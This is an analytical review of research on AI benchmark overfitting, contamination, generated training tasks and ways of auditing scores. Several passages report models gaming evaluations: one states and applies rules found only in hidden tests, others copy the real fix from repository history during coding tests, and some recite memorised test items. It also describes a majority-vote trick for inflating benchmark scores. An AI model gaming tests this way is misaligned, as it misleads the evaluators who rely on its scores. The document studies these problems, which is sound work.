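Studies of a network's internals are better evidence than its behaviour. Kumar and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello that had learned narrow rules for particular squares, and a Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by rough estimate. They also acknowledge that when a failure disappears from a newer model, the model may have unified its mechanisms or may just have been trained on more examples of that kind. Good behaviour therefore can't refute the hypothesis, and testing it requires measurements inside the network.

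Several groups have since made such measurements, and the results mostly count against blaming the fixed objective.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained what was left. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and more orderly, symmetric features emerged under ordinary gradient descent. The method worked only near a particular depth, which varied from picture to picture. They scored each network by the share of its weights that could change slightly while the picture remained recognisable. Three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same size, while theirs scored above zero on all three pictures. The measure is crude, since a weight with no effect on the picture would also count.

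Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Tracking all five jointly would take 242 dimensions of the network's internal activity, while tracking them separately would take 10 in total. During training, the activity shrank to about 10 dimensions. When the processes were not fully independent, the networks still leaned towards separate tracking early in training, even though this made their predictions worse. Gradient descent on a fixed objective was therefore enough for the networks to learn factoring, although the data divided into parts unusually cleanly.

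Lehman and Stanley co-wrote the most telling reply, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). Sheppard and colleagues trained one network to compress another's internal activity, and penalised the other network when its activity was hard to compress. This made the internals of a butterfly network visibly more regular. They then tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic. An ordinary run fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen. In the median comparison, the penalty shortened that delay about twelvefold. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that clever regularisation may achieve what had seemed to require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's.

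Removing the objective may not be enough, either. Earle and colleagues had AI agents breed images without a target, and one result was an image of a skull. They found no weight that controlled a feature of it such as the mouth.

The evidence that tidy internals matter in practice is more promising. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, began with networks that computed the V-shaped function y = |x|. They repeatedly retrained the networks on the right half only, first towards a different slope and then back, and checked what happened to the left half. Networks built by hand to treat both halves as one forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. The advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps, because a jump to a very different slope could break even the hand-built network. They describe the loss of good internal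 structure under narrow optimisation for performance as a form of Goodhart's law.

All this supports new training methods more than it supports dropping benchmarks. A model trained on generated tasks still learns by gradient descent and still earns reward for correct answers, so it can fracture in the same way. A generator might help if it introduced simple regularities before the tasks that depend on them.

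### Where the objective goes when a generator writes the tasks

A team that replaces benchmarks with tasks written by a language model can still end up fitting its training to a benchmark, because people write the prompt, choose which tasks to filter out and decide what the judge (the program or model that scores answers) will accept. For example, the team might ask for hard competition problems with whole-number answers simply because a program can check them. AIME, an American mathematics contest that developers also use as a benchmark, has the same format. A benchmark also influences training indirectly if the team rewrites the prompt whenever the model scores poorly on it.

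Training on generated tasks still has an objective, even when the prompt that generates them doesn't target a benchmark. Novelty search rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, whereas a generated task has a right answer and training rewards the model for reaching it. Benchmark-free training can, however, replace a single distant target with thousands of near ones. Stanley and Lehman exempt modest goals from their argument against objectives, and that exemption applies here. A filter that keeps tasks the model solves 20% to 80% of the time selects goals that are about one step away.

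Generated tasks have to be worth learning as well as the right difficulty. A generator can produce slightly longer sums forever, each at the right difficulty, and the model will learn only to do longer sums. Something has to judge which new tasks are worth having, and that judgement brings back a preference about what the model should learn. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues cited algorithms such as POET and OMNI, which generate problems and solutions together, as inspiration, but saw no established way to combine such a process with gradient descent for large models.

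Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, see goal-based optimisation and the search for novelty as complementary. Optimisation suits problems that are already defined, and novelty search finds new ones. Training on generated tasks fits this division reasonably well if the generator produces varied tasks and reinforcement learning then optimises the model on each one.

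### What it costs to reuse a test

The overfitting argument is better supported, because part of it is arithmetic. Suppose a team submits k models to a benchmark of n questions drawn at random from a large population of similar questions. A submission's error is the gap between its score on the n questions and its accuracy on the whole population.

If the team fixes all k models before seeing any scores, a standard inequality limits the chance that a given model's score is off by more than t to 2·exp(−2nt²). The chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times this limit. To keep the combined limit constant as k grows, t has to grow only very slowly, roughly as √(log k / n).

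If the team uses earlier scores to design later submissions, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n). Leaving out constant factors and using natural logarithms, a benchmark of 1,000 questions gives:

| Submissions (k) | Ignoring earlier scores, √(log k / n) | Exploiting earlier scores, up to √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 6.8 points | 32 points |
| 1,000 | 8.3 points | 100 points |

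These are rough upper limits. If 100 unrelated models all had a true accuracy of 50%, the highest score would on average be about 4 points too high.

An example helps explain the faster growth. Suppose a team that knows nothing about the subject faces a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It submits 100 sets of coin-flip answers, which score slightly above or below 50%. It then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of the 100 sets. Because each original score revealed a little about the answer key and the vote combines that information, this new entry will score about 60% on the benchmark, but only about 50% on new questions.

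Hardly anyone does this on purpose, but a team that repeatedly tries changes and keeps those that raise the score is doing a milder version of it. Its error should lie somewhere between the two columns. k can't be estimated from the number of published results, because most submissions happen in private.

A generator can nearly eliminate this error. If every test uses 1,000 new tasks, developers can't use earlier scores to work out the next test's answers. The best score among 100 models will still be too high, but testing that model again on a new batch corrects this. However, the new tasks come from the same generator, and developers can learn its patterns from earlier scores. Adding tasks gives a better estimate of performance on everything the generator could produce, but it doesn't make those tasks more like the work that people want done.

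### Hardt's case for benchmarks

Given those formulas, it is surprising that heavily reused benchmarks have worked at all. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has studied why they have, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

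Defenders of benchmarks also argue that shared tests have settled disputes in the past. Before the late 1980s, according to Lotfi and colleagues, AI had competing theories of intelligence and no common standard for choosing between them. In 1987 a speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and the field changed direction. The ImageNet result counts against the deception argument, because a benchmark led the field to take up neural networks when they were unfashionable.

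Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks can only select among approaches that already exist. Neural networks were available to select because a few stubborn researchers had kept working on them through two long slumps. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking discouraged exploration, but that AI's success since then seriously challenges the belief that progress needs exploration-driven research.

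The statistical argument for keeping named benchmarks concerns rankings. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), which summarises Hardt's view in order to dispute it, describes the best-known evidence. Researchers rebuilt the test sets of the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures. The models' accuracy changed, but their order stayed largely the same, which is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two methods is better.

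Rankings can be more reliable than scores. If reuse, or an unusually easy set of questions, raises every model's score by 5 points, the order stays the same. Models also tend to fail on the same questions, so comparing them on a shared test is more precise. If two models take the same 1,000-question test and disagree on only 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1 point. It would be about 2.2 points if each had taken a separate 1,000-question test and scored around 50%.

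Against this defence, the same position paper objects that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. Entrants to the ImageNet contest shared a training set, but language-model developers each assemble their own data, mostly in secret. One developer may have trained a model on a benchmark's format for weeks while another has not trained on it at all. Inflation then differs from model to model and can change the ranking. One possible repair is to give every model the same practice material before the test, so that the comparison no longer rewards whoever prepared most.

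### Goodhart's law applies to generators too

Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, but the law applies just as much to the reward on generated tasks. Stanley and Lehman's book illustrates a closely related idea with a story from British India, where the government paid for dead snakes and people began breeding cobras.

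A toy model makes the point more precise. Let a model's score on generated tasks be a + q, where a is its ability at the kind of work the tasks are meant to represent and q is its knack for the generator's quirks. Suppose candidate models vary independently in both, following bell curves with standard deviations of 3 points for a and 4 for q. If a team picks the top scorer, the expected share of its lead that comes from ability is

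3² / (3² + 4²) = 9/25 = 36%.

A 10-point lead then corresponds to 3.6 points of ability. The same formula would apply to a benchmark, so replacing the benchmark with a generator helps only if the generator's quirks affect scores less.

Using varied generators is the best way to weaken the effect of their quirks. If the team averages scores over four generators whose quirks are unrelated, the variance of q falls from 16 to 4, and ability's share of the lead rises to 9/13, or 69%. Four prompts to the same language model would probably achieve much less, because the tasks would share that model's biases and gaps. Training can also do worse than the toy model suggests, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward by exploiting a quirk, while choosing among finished candidates only favors those that already happen to suit the quirks.

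Critics of public benchmarks tend to overlook that thousands of outsiders can read them, find the questions with wrong answers and work out which tricks raise the score. A company's private generator may have worse faults that nobody outside the company can find.

### Without a common test

If one laboratory reports 75% on tasks from its own generator and another reports 60% on tasks from a different one, nobody can tell which model is better. Even within one laboratory, the training score may be useless for tracking progress. A generator designed to produce tasks the model solves about half the time will keep the success rate near 50%, however much the model improves.

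To compare models, laboratories must hold some part of the test fixed. They could agree on a generator, its version and a random seed, and all test on the resulting batch of tasks, but that batch and its scoring rule would form a benchmark, with the same reuse problems as any other from the first submission. They could instead draw a new batch for each round of comparison and run every model on it at the same time. This preserves the ranking within a round and protects the answer key, but makes old results hard to compare with new ones unless someone reruns the old models.

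Developers can use a common test without training towards it. A developer could train and select models entirely on generated tasks and run an outside benchmark once, at the end. With 1,000 questions and a single submission, the standard error of the score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Commercial pressure is as much of a problem as sampling error, because a developer who gets a disappointing result has a strong incentive to change something and test again.

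## Audits of released models: how much of a benchmark score carries over

Outsiders can't see how a developer trained a model, but they can test the finished model in ways the developer didn't prepare for. They can look for memorised test items, change familiar tasks slightly, or write new tasks of the same kind. Such audits measure how much of a benchmark score carries over. They are less useful for explaining why a score drops, partly because the new tasks may be harder than the originals. They also can't show how a model would have turned out if its developer had ignored benchmarks, because that would require a second model that differed only in that respect.

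### Base models that recite the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues tested four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks. They let each model keep generating text after it answered a question, then searched the output for other items from the same test set, ignoring anything already in the prompt.

An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer, word for word and in one piece. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution; a different working program did not count. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

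To measure how much the scores depended on leaked items, Qin and colleagues calculated an "Anti-Hack score", which marks every leaked item wrong but still counts it in the total. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's model 1.5 and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 1.3.

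The weakness of this score is that a model may have memorised a question that it could have solved anyway. The published figures allow a rough check, because they imply how often ERNIE answered correctly on the items it did not recite:

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Items recited | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on items not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100% | 4% | 100% (only 6 items) |
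| OpenBookQA | 85% | 99% | 14% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 91% | 17% | about 86% |
| GPQA | 35% | 59% | 33% | 50% |
| MMLU | 7% | 87% | 81% | 87% |

Only GPQA shows a large effect from memorisation. ERNIE solved 76% of the GPQA questions it recited and 50% of the rest, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole benchmark. Unless the recited questions happened to be easier, memorisation added about 9 points to ERNIE's GPQA score. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on GSM8K is very low because recited problems are marked wrong, but it solved most of the problems it had not recited. If recited items were left out of all 20 benchmarks instead of marked wrong, ERNIE would average about 84 and still rank first.

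That calculation is too favorable to ERNIE, though, because a model that can reproduce 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems has presumably seen the other six. Recall could therefore account for anywhere from about 1 point of ERNIE's average to 16.6 points or more. Narrowing that range would require testing the model on fresh variants.

A small loss is easier to interpret. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points even though the method counts every recited item against it, and a third of that loss comes from WinoGrande and isn't leakage. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. All four models "recited" about 13 or 14% of the benchmark in this way.

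The strict rule, which counts a leak only when a model recites both the question and its solution, also misses leaks. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions sometimes differ from the originals. ERNIE recited 99% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6% together with the HumanEval+ version of the solution, so it kept nearly all of its score under the strict rule. If reciting the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's average loss rises to 24.2 points and DeepSeek's to 3.5. Even this looser rule can miss leaks, because a model may have trained on the test without being able to recite it.

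These results complicate research on generated tasks, because most such experiments start from a public base model, and a model like ERNIE already scores 100% on HumanEval.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

MaxxBench (Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, October 2026) tests finished coding agents for benchmaxxing. According to Qin and colleagues, Lo and Lo took 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. This would hardly affect a good programmer, but an agent that had learned the original task might reproduce the old solution.

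Many agents' scores dropped sharply. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. With only 89 tasks, each drop has a standard error of up to 7 points, so both drops are probably real, but the difference between 15.8 and 13.3 points is too small to show that one model dropped more than the other.

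The altered tasks may also be harder, since an extra requirement gives a model another way to fail, and Qin and colleagues don't report testing for this. Kimi kept 81% of its original success rate and DeepSeek 82%. Those similar drops could mean that the changes cause nearly a fifth of otherwise successful attempts to fail regardless of the model, or that both models had overfitted to about the same degree.

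Testing a model trained before DeepSWE came out would help explain the drops. Such a model can't have learned the original tasks, so if it also lost about a fifth of its successes, that would mean the changes make the tasks harder. If it lost almost nothing, the drops for newer models would be good evidence of overfitting. Testing human programmers could serve the same purpose but would cost more.

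Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE, published all of the benchmark's tasks, along with complete records of agents attempting them. Anyone building a model after that could have trained on this material, deliberately or not, so there is some reason to be suspicious of later models' scores.

### Rules that only the grader contained

A score drop is indirect evidence, so researchers also look for output that a model couldn't produce unless the test had influenced its training. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents command-line tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had stated rules found only in those tests, as if they were part of its instructions. According to Qin and colleagues, it did so in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict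 one of these rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

Qin and colleagues tried to reproduce this in two ways. They first let each model work normally on 63 tasks and had an automatic judge look for hidden rules in what it wrote. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one on 9 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1, a difference that would arise less than 2% of the time if the two models were equally prone to it. They then wrote the opening of each model's reasoning, using words that led it to list its instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3.

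One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and the instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Choral singing has conventional ranges, so a model could guess something close. Kimi K3's 6 tasks roughly indicate how often guesses and the judge's mistakes produce a false alarm.

Another case is harder to explain as guessing. On a task about radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction because the physics might require it. It then decided that its instructions forbade the correction, although they didn't mention it, and submitted an answer that passed the hidden test.

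How much this helped its score is unclear. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)*, a comparison page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists Kimi K3 at 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, the same firm measured 67% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Moonshot itself measured 65.7%. If Kimi K3.1 Pro solved those 9 tasks only because it used the rules, that would explain about 14 points of the 54-point rise. It may also have used rules on other tasks without mentioning them, which would make the share larger. But some of the improvement is probably real, since the model also gained 312 rating points on GDPval-AA, which tests realistic office work.

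The biology software company LatchBio ran Kimi K3 on its own biology benchmarks and read many of the 2,544 records of the model's work. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, LatchBio reports that the model kept referring to a "grader", even on tasks that had none, and spent much of its effort working out what the test's author wanted. Kimi K3 did about as well on these benchmarks as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, although its coding scores matched those of much newer ones.

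Weaker results in biology don't prove that a model was tuned to benchmarks, because it can simply be better at coding. The preoccupation with graders could come from any reinforcement learning in which a program scores the answers. Programs also score generated tasks, so training on those instead of the benchmark might not remove the preoccupation.

### DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro

The original version of DeepSWE was an attempt to show that an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, was misleading. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the public history of software projects. Its makers find a past bug fix or new feature, restore the code to its earlier state, and ask an agent to make the change again, so the solution may be in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that DeepSWE's 113 tasks are new and that their solutions were never added to the projects.

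Models scored very differently on DeepSWE, which Datacurve released in May 2026, than on the older SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the leading models' scores fall within 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro but spread across 70 points on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 came first on DeepSWE with 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

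VentureBeat takes Haiku's drop in score as a sign that some models had scored higher than they deserved on easier, possibly contaminated tasks. The length of the solutions could explain the drop just as well. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, while its instructions are less than half as long. If a DeepSWE task required success on 5.5 independent SWE-Bench Pro tasks, a model with a 39% chance on each would succeed about 0.6% of the time, or less than once in 113 tasks. Real programming work doesn't divide into equal, independent parts, but the example shows that a score can fall from 39% to zero without any overfitting.

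The two benchmarks also differ in how reliably they grade. Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. On SWE-Bench Pro, the automatic grader rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. On DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. In one case, an agent solved the problem but failed because the test looked for a function that existed only in the original programmer's version.

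These two error rates add up to the roughly one-third of trials that Datacurve says were misgraded, so they appear to be shares of all trials. If so, the grader made scores about 15 points too low on average, whereas complaints about benchmarks usually concern scores that are too high.

The benchmark also overstated some results because its test environment included each project's full history, with the real fix in it. In more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 looked up the fix and copied it. These copied fixes accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and about 25% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. Copying the fix during the test makes a score misleading even if nothing went wrong in training. DeepSWE prevents this by leaving out the later history.

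The instructions also mattered. SWE-Bench Pro's prompt told models not to modify the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in only 28% and 18% of their runs on it, compared with over 80% of their DeepSWE runs. The two benchmarks therefore differ in the age and length of their tasks, their graders and their instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of contamination. The comparison is still good evidence that scores on SWE-Bench Pro don't predict scores on longer, better-graded tasks. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result, and its judge was a language model that reviewed only about 90 runs per model on each benchmark.

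Even code that passes a reliable test may not be good enough for real work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark. This could happen without memorisation, because the tests check only part of what a maintainer cares about.

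### When the top scores run together

A benchmark can also stop being useful because the best models all get practically the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this kind of saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, divided the gap by its standard error SE, and converted the result into an index between 0 and 1:

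R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models have nearly equal scores, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the standard error was calculated. The usual formula uses the number of questions, but this analysis used the square root of that number so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. By the usual formula, the standard error of the gap is 0.44 points, so the gap is unmistakable and the saturation index is practically 0. With the square root, the benchmark counts as having 100 questions, so the standard error is 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which is high saturation.

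Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by recalculating the index with the full number of questions. The benchmarks kept roughly the same order from least to most saturated, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands, so the order is more trustworthy than the count. They also found that larger benchmarks saturate less, but this is partly because the index is defined to fall as the number of questions rises.

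The most surprising result is that benchmarks with private test data did not visibly stay useful for longer than public ones, as would be expected if models improved their scores mainly by memorising public questions. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers instead keep optimising for a familiar format, even when they can't see the questions.

But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated as often as the rest, about half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four did. So on a simple count, even finding that none had saturated would not have been convincing evidence that privacy helps. The study gives no reason to rely on keeping benchmarks private, though it is also little evidence that doing so doesn't work.

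Age is a weaker predictor of saturation than the paper's abstract suggests. The share of benchmarks that were saturated was 43% for those less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts saturated less than others of similar age. The 14 built from templates, the simplest way to generate tasks, did not differ significantly from the rest. Benchmarks written entirely by machine showed little saturation, but they were also recent.

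None of this measures overfitting directly. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the top scores may bunch together because the models have mastered the task. If two models both score 97%, the benchmark looks equally saturated whether they mastered the task or memorised the answers.

### Earlier replications

The cleanest way to test whether a score carries over is to write a new version of the benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and kept the problems private.

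"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked more thoroughly than most later audits that its new problems were as hard as the GSM8K problems they were modeled on. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so couldn't have trained on it, each scored about the same on both sets.

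The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models, showed a gap at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed hardly any gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test. Overfitted models had also learned to solve some problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

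Zhang and colleagues then asked whether leakage explained the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' published training data contained a few test problems, yet these models showed almost no gap. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the test text a relatively low probability.

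That last model is a reason to doubt that generated data avoids the problem. Its developers had used generated data to train a reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems, even if the problems themselves never appeared in training. They also suggest that developers may have collected similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores. An outside audit can't separate these causes, so other researchers have contaminated training data on purpose.

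GSM1k followed the example of *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They report that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

These drops are larger than those on GSM1k, but Recht and colleagues attributed them to slightly harder images, to which the models generalized poorly, rather than to overfitting to the test set. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, each extra point of accuracy on those images should have brought less than a point on the new ones. Instead, it brought about 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

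## Controlled experiments on what raises a benchmark score

In a controlled experiment, researchers train copies of the same model with one difference between them and compare the scores. Such experiments have raised benchmark scores by giving a model practice with the type of task, by putting rewritten test questions into its training data, and even by rewarding its answers at random. Any of these can also happen by accident in training on generated tasks, so researchers have to rule them out before crediting the tasks with a higher score.

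### Practice on the type of task

A model can be trained for a test without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers do it when they add exam-style questions and answers to the pretraining text. They also do it when they choose pretraining data by testing mixtures on benchmarks, as the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are concerned that some models have had far more of this training than others, which makes the scores hard to compare, but they don't consider it cheating.

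They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports begin to mention such practices. Models that used more computation in pretraining score higher, so they fitted a formula that allows for this:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the pretraining computation, and c is the point below which models score no better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

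Then they gave all 56 models the same practice material before testing them again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little.

Models with more pretraining still scored higher after this much fine-tuning, so it had not simply made all models alike. The formula fitted the MMLU scores better than before, explaining 99% of the variation, up from 94%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups on this material removed the difference.

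Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from skill at multiple choice. MMLU questions list four options, and the model answers with a letter. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, normally list no options, and the evaluation software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. On those, newer models led by about a point at most. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the lead grew to 11 or 12 points. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to 1. Memorised questions are a poor explanation for the lead, because it depends so much on the format.

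A generator that produces multiple-choice questions could therefore raise an MMLU score by several points without teaching the model any new facts. The newer models did have a practical advantage, since Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which used a similar amount of computation in pretraining but needs far more to run.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied equal practice much more widely. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuned every model on every benchmark's official training set before testing it. They then checked whether different benchmarks put the models in the same order, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

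τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 without the practice and 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks, on average, ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order without the practice and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

There is evidence that the fine-tuning did not create this agreement. The researchers also ranked base models by how well they predicted recent text before any fine-tuning, and this ranking largely matched the ranking by benchmark score after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The match was much weaker (τ = 0.51) for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

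Equal practice measures how good a model can become at a task, which may differ from how good it is today. It also requires models that outsiders can fine-tune, and some commercial providers don't make that easy. But it may improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theoretic analysis, proves that if every model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, which ranks models by their underlying quality. Current benchmarks have no stable outcome in that analysis.

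The method could also serve as a control in research on generated tasks. After training a model on generated tasks, researchers can give both it and the original model the same practice on the benchmark's type of task, then test both again. If the trained model's lead disappears, that lead probably came from practice with that type of task.

### Rewritten test questions

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses "soft contamination" to mean training on "semantic duplicates" of test items. A semantic duplicate shares hardly any wording with the test item, but learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

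Researchers looked for semantic duplicates of test problems in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data for the items closest in meaning to each test problem, and had a language model judge the matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The filters that developers normally use removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5%, and all the filters together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

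The figure for MBPP partly reflects how ordinary its exercises are. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such a function. A clearer fault was that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or rewritten copies of one half. The table shows the model's accuracy on the other half and on a control benchmark from a similar field.

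| Fine-tuning data | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (reasoning about stories) | | *TrueDetective* |
| None | 66% | 28% |
| Exact copies | 87% | 28% |
| Rewritten copies | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65–69% | 25–27% |
| **ZebraLogic** | | *ARC-Challenge* |
| None | 37% | 50% |
| Exact copies | 43% | 50% |
| Rewritten copies | 28–37% | 49–51% |
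| **MBPP** | | *HumanEval* |
| None | 46% | 55% |
| Exact copies | 49% | 49% |
| Rewritten copies | 54% | 67% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points even on stories the model had never seen in any form. Training on texts about similar subjects had almost no effect, so the gain came from practising that kind of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones.

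The evidence that the gain stops there is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing earns about 24%, and a moderate improvement may not show up on a test this hard for the model. ARC-Challenge's science questions have little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval is by far the closest match to its benchmark, and the score there rose by 12 points. The training answers also included step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Better teachers produced larger gains, so Olmo 3 may have learned partly by imitating a better method.

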